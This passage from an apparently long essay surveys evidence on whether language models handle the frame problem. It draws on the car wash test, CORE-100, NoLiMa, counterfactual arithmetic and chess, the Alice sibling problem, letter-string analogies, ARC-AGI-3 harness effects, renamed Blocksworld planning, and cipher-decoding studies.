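Four days after the post, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 were right some of the time. Of these 530 answers, 106 (20 per cent) were correct.

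The scores didn't follow the models' general ability very closely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were right ten times out of ten, but so was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. GPT-5 scored seven and its successor GPT-5.2 scored zero. Some correct answers also relied on reasons unrelated to the car's location. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first attempt because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It repeated this argument in all ten later attempts but concluded each time that one should walk.

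Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten attempts. But this was a quick online poll with two buttons, so some people may have answered carelessly, and others may have imagined the car was already at the car wash. Although the poll is a fair comparison for a model's immediate answer, it is a poor estimate of how many people would leave without the car.

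Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll with the original wording, 37 of 50 models still recommended walking. When Opper replaced the option "drive" with "take my car", all six models polled chose it. The new wording mentions the car in the answer option, so the models no longer have to supply it. One of the six also mentioned the "AI car wash test". Because of this contamination, correct answers to the original question are now weak evidence.

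### Knowing a fact and using it

The models that fail generally know that a car has to be at the car wash. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with the distance changed to 100 metres, 20 times under each of several conditions. Without any help, it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but a model couldn't use it without knowing that the car has to be there.

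In another condition, the prompt said what kind of car it was and that it was parked in the driveway at home. The model now had the missing fact in its context window, yet it recommended driving only 6 times out of 20. It recommended driving 17 times out of 20 when the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before answering. In all 17 of those runs it had described the task as something to be done to the car, such as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described the task as getting the person there.

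This fits the account of chain of thought as a way for a model to retrieve relevant knowledge. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, that requirement is part of the text and can influence the answer. But this works only if the model describes the task correctly, which already requires some ability to pick out what matters.

The instruction to describe the situation and task can also fail inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction produced 100 correct answers out of 100 on its own, but 0 and 6 out of 20 inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products. Both studies used a single question, so they don't show how well the instruction works on other questions.

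*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same weakness with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions. Each asks for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and includes numbers that might prompt a calculation. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, objected to the plan and declined to help with it in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent, and eight of the models did so in fewer than 30 per cent.

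These percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had already got wrong and rewrote ones that it found too easy. The pattern of failures is more informative. The more irrelevant numbers a question contained, the less often the models avoided the trap, so failing to filter out irrelevant details seems to make the relevant one harder to find. The models usually knew the underlying fact when asked about it outside the task. Some pointed out the problem and then carried on regardless, as GLM-5.1 did in 86.2 per cent of the cases in which it had explicitly recognised the trap. A model therefore has to notice a relevant fact and also adjust its answer to fit.

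### The same question without the requirement

A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it is biased towards driving. To tell these explanations apart, Li and colleagues also ask about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and can leave the car at home. If a model answers "drive" to both questions, its first answer doesn't show that it took into account what the car was needed for.

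They first tested seven open models by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly each model preferred walking or driving. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. A model that understood that the car must be at the car wash would choose driving at any distance. Instead, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips. Qwen3-32B switched from walking to driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car had some effect, but the model seemed to weigh it against the short distance, when it should have made the distance irrelevant.

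One of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving to the car wash at every distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small push towards driving was enough to make it choose driving. In Wunderlich's test, where the question was worded differently and the model had to give a reason, it was right in only one of ten attempts.

Li and colleagues then wrote CORE-100, a test made of 100 pairs of everyday questions in which changing a few words adds or removes a requirement. For instance, replacing "couch" with "lamp" should change the answer, because a couch is too heavy to carry on foot. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the option that meets the requirement, such as driving, when the requirement was present and when it was absent. The last column is the difference between these two rates, which would be 100 for a model that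 always responded correctly to the change and 0 for one that ignored it.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on questions where the requirement applies, but it ranked fourth among the ten models overall because it often acted on requirements that weren't there. All ten models made that mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. A person who drives to the shop to buy a lamp hasn't done anything foolish, but her choice doesn't show that she thought about what she would have to carry.

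This is close to the test needed to support the "solved" verdict. The best model did about as well as the human raters, even though the comparison favours the raters because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which most of them agreed. But the test supplies both options, so the model never has to come up with its own plan.

The remaining errors were most common when something had to be present at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash. The models answered these questions correctly 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds of requirement, such as opening hours or a tool that can't do the job. GPT-5.4 answered only 47 per cent of the presence questions correctly. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving 46 per cent of the time on average.

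In each of the 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the unstated requirement at least as often as it missed it. This is not what we would expect if the model borrowed its sense of relevance from what people choose to write about. People who write about whether to walk or drive mostly discuss distance, time and parking, and hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Either models can learn such connections from text anyway, or contamination from the famous car wash question helped with similar ones. Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the scenarios cover many subjects besides cars.

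Simple advice in the prompt doesn't remove the errors. Li and colleagues asked four models to list the conditions for reaching the goal before answering. GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed when a requirement applied, but when none did, it chose the more demanding option 5 percentage points more often. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable raised its rate of the same error by 31 percentage points. These prompts made the models more cautious, but no better at telling when caution was needed.

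### Finding a fact that shares no words with the question

Finding a needed fact in a long text when the fact doesn't look like the question falls between filtering a short list and thinking of something nobody has mentioned. NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", is a 2025 test of such cases. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki, because the opera house is in Dresden, but the text never mentions the city, so a program that searched for "Dresden" would find nothing.

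A model has to get the link between the opera house and the city from its weights and apply it to a sentence that may be thousands of words away. This is harder for attention than matching the same word in two places, because an association probably gives the right sentence a smaller advantage over the others, and attention requires a larger advantage to pick out the right sentence in a long text.

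Small models do badly at picking out what matters. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B answered 36.7 per cent of questions correctly on the NoLiMa test when the text was about 4,000 tokens long, but only 17.2 per cent at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3 4B's score fell from 30.6 to 4.0 per cent. On another test of questions about long texts, Qwen2.5's score fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 per cent over the same range of lengths, so length alone doesn't account for the low NoLiMa scores.

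Ignorance of the associations doesn't explain all of the failures either. The same paper proposes adjusting how a model handles the positions of words, depending on the question. This raised Qwen2.5's score to 56.5 per cent on the shorter texts and 29.1 per cent on the longer ones, without teaching it any new associations. The large models of 2026 may do far better than these two. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess, since the text has a limited number of people to choose from. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) deals with this by requiring models to cite the sentence that supports their answer, in texts of up to a million characters.

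One puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is how someone thinking of bananas comes to look up mandolins. NoLiMa comes closer to this puzzle than any keyword search does, because the model gets one of two associated words and has to supply the other. But the question still helps the model a lot. It names Dresden and implies that the text contains an answer, which the model can reach through a single association.

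Suppose someone instead asked for a German city that would be new to Yuki. Before suggesting Dresden, the model would have to connect it with the opera house, although the question mentions neither and doesn't hint that the text rules out any city. That would test the kind of finding that worried Fodor. It would still be easier than the car-wash question in one respect, because the fact would be written down somewhere.

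## Performance in unfamiliar situations

If language models get their judgements of relevance only from human writing, they should do worse on a task that keeps its structure but departs from what people usually write. Arithmetic in base nine is an example, because the method is the same as in base ten but a column carries over at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 27 in either base, one first adds 5 and 7 to get twelve. In base ten, one writes 2 and carries 1, which gives 62. In base nine, twelve is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1, which gives 63.

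Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such variants counterfactual tasks. They describe a task as a function that turns an input into an output under certain conditions, which for addition include the base. A model that has learned a general method should do about as well when the conditions change, as long as it knows what they are. A model that has only learned what answers look like under the usual conditions should do much worse. (Other researchers have applied the same idea to planning problems by renaming the actions.)

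With a chain of thought, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2 per cent of the time in base ten but only 38.6 per cent in base nine. It had mostly understood the instruction, since it could name the next number in base nine 90 per cent of the time. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but much rarer. One would expect this pattern if the model's accuracy depended on how often people use each base.

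Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base nine may be slightly harder, because its sums have more digits on average, but that can hardly explain a gap of 60 points. GPT-4 was also able to do the calculation, since it scored 88.4 per cent in base nine after seeing 16 worked examples, but it didn't reliably apply the method when it had only the instruction.

Of the 11 tasks Wu and colleagues studied, chess comes closest to the frame problem. GPT-4 had to judge whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal, and it was right 87.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the starting places of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Yet it always answered correctly when they asked where the knights and bishops started. Like the models that had learned that a car has to be at the car wash, GPT-4 had the relevant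 information but didn't use it.

These results support the claim that language models have masked the frame problem, but not the strict form of that claim, since GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks. Models that did well on an ordinary task also tended to do well on its altered version, which suggests that some of what they had learned was general. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. They suspect that people with little time would also do worse under unfamiliar conditions, but they report no human scores.

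### Alice's brother

Researchers can also keep a problem's rules and change only the numbers. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. The problem doesn't state this, so a model has to infer it.

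GPT-4o answered 64.9 per cent of such questions correctly and Claude 3 Opus 43.1 per cent, while most of the other models scored below 20 per cent. Accuracy also depended heavily on the numbers in the problem. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. The usual mistake was to count Alice's sisters but leave out Alice.

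Harder arithmetic can't explain this, since no number in these problems was larger than seven. The models also knew that Alice was a girl and were able to add one to her number of sisters. When Nezhurina and colleagues instead asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, the models were nearly always right whatever the numbers. They failed to count Alice only when asked how many sisters her brother had. Adding the redundant sentence that Alice is female raised the average score.

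The result doesn't fit masking neatly either. Small numbers of sisters may be more common in print, but accuracy also swung from one set of numbers to another after Nezhurina and colleagues added 60 to each number, and nobody writes about families that large. The models seem to have used a simple fact unreliably even when no version of the problem was clearly more familiar than another. Whatever the cause, this counts against the claim that the models of 2024 had solved the frame problem.

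The reasoning model o1-preview almost always solved a harder version about cousins, but its accuracy on another version, about two overlapping groups of colleagues, ranged from below 60 to above 80 per cent depending on a single number in the problem. By then the original problem was public, and Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that a newer Claude model had been trained on it.

### Shuffled alphabets

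Analogy was Fodor's purest example of isotropy, and researchers have argued over whether language models can draw analogies between strings of letters. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because they assume that what matters is the last letter's place in the alphabet. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of letter-string problem.

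Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar sequences in its training data. Hodel and West therefore changed the alphabet itself in *Response* (2023). Lewis and Mitchell did the same in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using 28 shuffled alphabets and nine made of symbols. If *e* and *m* trade places, the letter after *l* is *e*, so *ijkl* should become *ijke*. The prompt includes the new alphabet along with the problem.

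On the simplest problems, people answered 75.4 per cent correctly across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8 per cent for GPT-3 and 45.2 per cent for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. But on harder problems, where the second string also differed in some other way, such as running backwards, people's accuracy fell to 35.8 per cent and GPT-4's to 27.1 per cent. With three such complications, both did badly with every alphabet.

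Unfamiliar symbols don't always make a problem much harder for a model. In another test, the task was to fill a gap in a three-by-three grid of digits that followed a pattern. GPT-4 scored 81.0 per cent, above the human score of 71.5, and it did almost as well when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols. When they moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4's score fell to 47.7 per cent, while people scored 77.1. A gap at the end suits a system that predicts what comes next, so the difficulty may have come more from how the model produces answers than from the pattern itself.

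Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They accepted that GPT-4 did worse than people with a shuffled alphabet, but attributed this to poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning. Using a new alphabet requires working out where each letter stands in a list, and language models are known to count badly. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people, and nobody had told it to use code to find the letters' positions. Its mistakes also resembled people's, in that 46 per cent of its wrong answers followed a simpler rule that fitted the example, compared with 39 per cent of people's.

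This is good evidence that GPT-4 could identify which relation mattered. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two set-ups differed in more than code. GPT-4 had to give only its answer when working without code, but it usually wrote a long chain of thought when using code, and this alone may have helped. Webb and colleagues also used only 120 problems with code and marked the answers by hand. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and many of the simplest problems require little more counting than that.

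The dispute has limited bearing on Fodor's argument. A letter-string problem presents two strings as analogous, so the solver has to work out how they are alike but doesn't have to think of comparing them.

### Games without instructions

All the tests discussed so far used models from 2024 or earlier, and those with an altered rule told the model what the rule was. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games whose rules the player has to discover. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The player has to try actions to work out what each one changes and what it leaves alone. In Reiter's method for the persistence version of the frame problem, a programmer supplies that information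 in advance.

Models can get little direct help from human writing, because the games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist as they move, that they can collide, and that some of them pursue goals. The designers also tried to make the games different from existing ones and from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. This standard of novelty is unusually definite, but it compares the games with one another, not with a model's training data.

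A model's score on a level depends on the number of actions it needs:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions.

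The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels at the first attempt, not that a typical person could solve them all. The foundation sent games back for changes when too few people solved them, so the set contained only games that some people could solve. OpenAI has estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

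When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the games used to test leading models, at 0.50 per cent. A model gets at least 4 per cent for any level it solves before the cut-off, so Opus 4.6 must have left at least seven eighths of the levels unsolved, by weight. Scores then rose quickly. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for AI agents, cites a July result of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model would get that score if it solved every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline.

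In ARC-AGI-3, actions in the game count towards the score, but thinking does not. A model could consider thousands of irrelevant possibilities between two moves, as R1D1 did while the bomb ticked, without affecting its score. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the computational version of the frame problem. Cost is a rough measure of the effort involved. Astra's best run with this set-up cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

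### What the harness keeps

On the same games, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that feeds the model each frame and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to write as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, compaction shortens it so that the model can still use its earlier work.

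The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol used the Standard harness.

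OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had examined the effect of the harness in July. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Since each frame has 4,096 cells, the record could hold at most 42 complete frames. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

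OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score, but the model was handicapped by losing its reasoning after every move. A person with the same handicap would also play badly, even if she were good at noticing what matters.

Of the better harness's two changes, preserving the model's reasoning and compaction, only compaction involves selecting what to keep. Preserving the reasoning lets the model wait until it faces a later move before picking out the useful thoughts, and attention is well suited to that. Compaction has to keep some things and drop others before anyone knows which of them the next level will require. Deleting the oldest messages also selects, by the crude rule that recent events matter most, which works poorly in a game whose later levels build on earlier lessons. OpenAI gives only a combined score for its two changes, so one can't tell how much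 of the gain came from compaction. But neither change gives the model any information about a particular game, so the engineers didn't tell Astra what mattered in it.

The Standard harness is in one way the better test of relevance, because the model has to decide in advance what to write down. Astra kept very compact notes. One recorded the player's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Another matched each control to the part of the machinery it operated. These are fluents and the actions that change them, much like those a programmer would once have written for a classical robot, except that Astra had to discover them. Its lower score with this harness suggests that choosing what to remember is harder than finding it when needed, though the loss of private reasoning may have hurt in other ways too.

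A harness can also contain a lot of human judgement. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. In a variant of another game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but in a different game the score stayed at 0.0. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could read the frames well enough, and that a harness designed around particular games doesn't reliably help with others.

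Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. If so, much of the difference between Opus 5 and Astra could come from software around the model. But this is the vendor's own figure, and the foundation warns that a harness can score 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human solutions. An independent run on the private games would show whether the claim holds.

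### Explaining the rapid rise

Better memory can't explain the whole increase, because Astra scored far higher than earlier models with the Standard harness too. Training on similar games might explain it. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent more puzzles of the same type, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. Google's Gemini 3 had evidently learned a good deal about such puzzles in training, because while solving one it used the tests' standard code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the name of the test.

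The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to train a model for, because most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones. But a developer can invent thousands of games with other mechanics to train on, and ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't describe its training data. Such training would weaken the case that Astra can cope with any unfamiliar situation. It would not be masking as critics originally described it, because Astra could not have learned what matters in a private game from human text. It would have learned a general way of finding out, at least for games on a grid.

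The number of actions supports this reading. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. A model choosing actions at random would need far more. Astra also could not have memorised the solutions unless the private games had leaked. The most plausible explanation is that it works out the rules of new games, perhaps helped by training on similar ones.

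Winning a game doesn't prove that a model has learned all its rules. The taxi model, for example, found the shortest routes without a good map, and only detours revealed the problem. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) address this with AutumnBench, which combines interactive environments with separate challenges that test what a model has learned about them. A model that had learned only a winning routine should do worse on these challenges than one that understood the environment. The researchers collected results from people as well as models, and they keep some problems private to prevent leaks.

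Real generalisation should also extend beyond games. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. Each game is what Jaeger and colleagues call a small world. Its rules are hidden at first, but everything that could matter is in the grid or in what has already happened there, so a remote fact such as deforestation in Borneo cannot turn out to be relevant. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models can find what matters only where people have written about it, but they have little bearing on Fodor's worry that anything a thinker knows might matter.

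## Whether reasoning training changed the evidence

Many of the worst results in unfamiliar situations, such as GPT-4's 38.6 per cent in base nine, came from models without reasoning training. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train such models mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. If this training only helped models recall familiar solutions, they should still fail when a familiar problem is put in unfamiliar words. Planning problems are a good test of this because researchers have given the same ones to both earlier models and reasoning models.

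### Blocks under false names

It is hard to tell from answers to everyday planning questions whether a model is planning or remembering what people usually do. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses problems with explicit rules, where a program can check any plan. In Blocksworld, the best known of these, a hand rearranges blocks on a table using four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The hand can hold only one block and can't lift a block that has another on top. The prompt states when each action is possible and which facts it makes true or false.

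Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but replaces the words. Picking up becomes "attack", putting down "succumb", unstacking "feast" and stacking "overcome". A block on the table is a "planet", a block with nothing on it is a "province", and "harmony" means the hand is empty. "b craves c" means b is on top of c.

Suppose b craves c and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b. In ordinary words, this means to unstack b from c, put b down, pick up c, and stack it on b. The model gets the full rules, which are enough to solve the problem, but not this translation. A classical planner, a program that searches for plans, does equally well with either vocabulary because it doesn't use the words' meanings.

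The gap between a model's scores on the plain and renamed versions indicates how much it depends on familiar words. People would probably also find it harder to plan with provinces that crave one another, so a model could understand the rules and still show a modest gap. A model that solves most of the plain problems and almost none of the renamed ones is less likely to understand the rules.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 planning problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model before o1 on the plain version, solved 62.6 per cent of the problems, but only 0.8 per cent under the Mystery version's false names. No model before o1 reached 5 per cent on the Mystery version. Even when the prompt explained what each false name meant, GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent. This is a damaging result because language models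 are very good at translation, so a model that could plan with blocks should have been able to translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back.

o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the Mystery ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the names with random strings, in case o1 had seen the published Mystery vocabulary in training, and it solved 37.3 per cent.

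### How the gap shrank

o1 differs from Llama in many ways, so its success can't all be credited to reasoning training. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, offer a closer comparison between Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on it. On 300 problems with four blocks, Qwen solved 21 per cent of the plain version and none of the renamed one. QwQ solved 96 and 35 per cent.

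Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested stronger models on much harder tasks, and later extended the study to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and made a second version of each task with the names replaced by random strings. The models could not use tools. The last column of the table gives the number of renamed tasks each model solved as a percentage of the number it solved with the original names.

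| Model | Study | Plain names | Renamed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Valmeekam and colleagues | 62.6% | 0.8% | 1% |
| o1-preview | Valmeekam and colleagues | 97.8% | 52.8% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Kharlapenko and colleagues | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Kharlapenko and colleagues | 96% | 35% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | Corrêa and colleagues | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Corrêa and colleagues | 43.6% | 25.8% | 59% |
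| GPT-5 | Corrêa and colleagues | 56.9% | 42.2% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Corrêa and colleagues | 68.1% | 64.2% | 94% |

The scores are not comparable between studies, but the models in the table without reasoning training lost almost all of their score when the problems were renamed. GPT-4.1 did better on the easier problems that Kharlapenko and colleagues used. With a chain of thought, it solved 92 per cent of the plain version and 18 per cent of the renamed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks with plain names, while the best classical planner, given half an hour per task, solved 234. With random names, Gemini still solved 231.

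Language models can do some planning with meaningless names without reasoning training. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems step by step. Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model told to reason through the changes of state, solved 67.5 per cent with the original names and 40.0 per cent once all of them had been replaced. The sample is small, and the problems came from a set in which half the solutions took four steps or fewer. But the result suggests that the near-zero scores of other ordinary models partly reflect harder problems or misleading names, rather than a complete inability to plan without familiar words.

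Misleading names affect accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ the same logical problems under 15 sets of names, and its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent. It did worst when the false names suggested a coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the names were unrelated. One would expect this of a model that has to overcome borrowed relevance, since the familiar rules about what follows what in a garden are wrong in these problems.

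Gemini recognised some of the renamed domains, but this doesn't explain why changing the names lowered its score so little. Its reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and never recognised the other four. When the names changed, the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition may still have helped on individual tasks.

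These results count against the claim that models can succeed only on problems that human texts have prepared them for. But they cover a narrow ability, because the prompt states every fact and rule. The model has to work out what its actions change and what they leave unchanged, but it never has to think of a consideration that the prompt doesn't mention.

### What the written steps do

o1-preview's answer to the small Mystery problem above shows how writing can help. Under each action, the answer listed the facts the action required, where each had come from, and which facts the action added and deleted. Attacking c, the third step, required three facts. The answer marked "province object c" as a result of the first step, "harmony" as restored in the second, and "planet object c" as an initial fact.

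The last of these is a persistence inference. Object c was a planet at the start, and neither of the first two actions had affected that, so it was still a planet. The answer recorded only changes and left everything else as the opening description had it, as a sleeping dog program would. With these steps in the context window, the model can look up an intermediate state instead of recomputing it, and it can carry out more consecutive steps than its fixed layers would otherwise allow.

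In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues measured how much Gemini 3 Pro writes when it has to dig out blocks buried in towers and stack them in a given order. They work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest possible plan, whether the scene was small or large.

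That figure is too low for Gemini to have been restating the whole scene after every step. A scene with 100 blocks to collect contains at least 500 blocks in total, and naming each one would take more than 500 tokens. Gemini's effort grew with the number of things it had to do rather than the number of things that stayed the same, as a solution to the computational version of the frame problem requires.

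The model may not have been following every change either. When each tower held at most one of the wanted blocks, it was enough to clear each tower down to the wanted block and then build. When two wanted blocks shared a tower, the model solved about as many problems, but its plans were usually 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that it fell back on a less efficient routine, and they can't rule out that it was repeating a pattern rather than simulating each state.

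Researchers also disagree about how literally to take the written steps. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against treating them as a record of thought, and points out that the summaries some companies publish may be rationalisations made afterwards. Bohnet and colleagues' examples of Gemini's reasoning are such summaries, though the token counts they report cover the full reasoning text.

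Kharlapenko and colleagues avoid the difficulty by looking at the model's internal vectors. As QwQ wrote about a Mystery problem, its vectors for "attack" and for the same action's names in other vocabularies became more alike, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. The model seemed to be replacing each word's ordinary meaning with its role in the puzzle. To test whether this affected accuracy, the researchers took vectors from late in successful attempts and mixed them into the early part of new ones. Accuracy rose from 33 to as much as 43 per cent, though the average gain was smaller. Even random vectors helped a little in the early layers, apparently by weakening the misleading meanings.

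When the ordinary Qwen model read what QwQ had written, its vectors changed in much the same way. So the model could already give old words new roles before reasoning training. The training got it to write text long enough, and of the right kind, for that ability to be useful.

More computation may account for part of the improvement. Valmeekam and colleagues paid about $42 per 100 problems for o1-preview and 65 cents for GPT-4o. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam et al., 2025) reports a case study in which other ways of using extra computation matched o1's performance at the same price.

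### Whether o1 still favours probable text

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether o1 was still biased towards the kind of text people write. The test used simple ciphers, such as one that moves every letter one place along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "dbu". The decoding method is the same whether or not the message makes sense. Yet o1 decoded 92 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a highly probable sentence, and only 47 per cent when it was a very improbable one. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable cases.

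o1 did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. McCoy and colleagues conclude that reasoning training reduces the sensitivity to probability but may not remove it. That fits the planning results. A model that only copied familiar text couldn't decode half the improbable messages, while one that simply applied the rule wouldn't care what the message said.

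### The Illusion of Thinking

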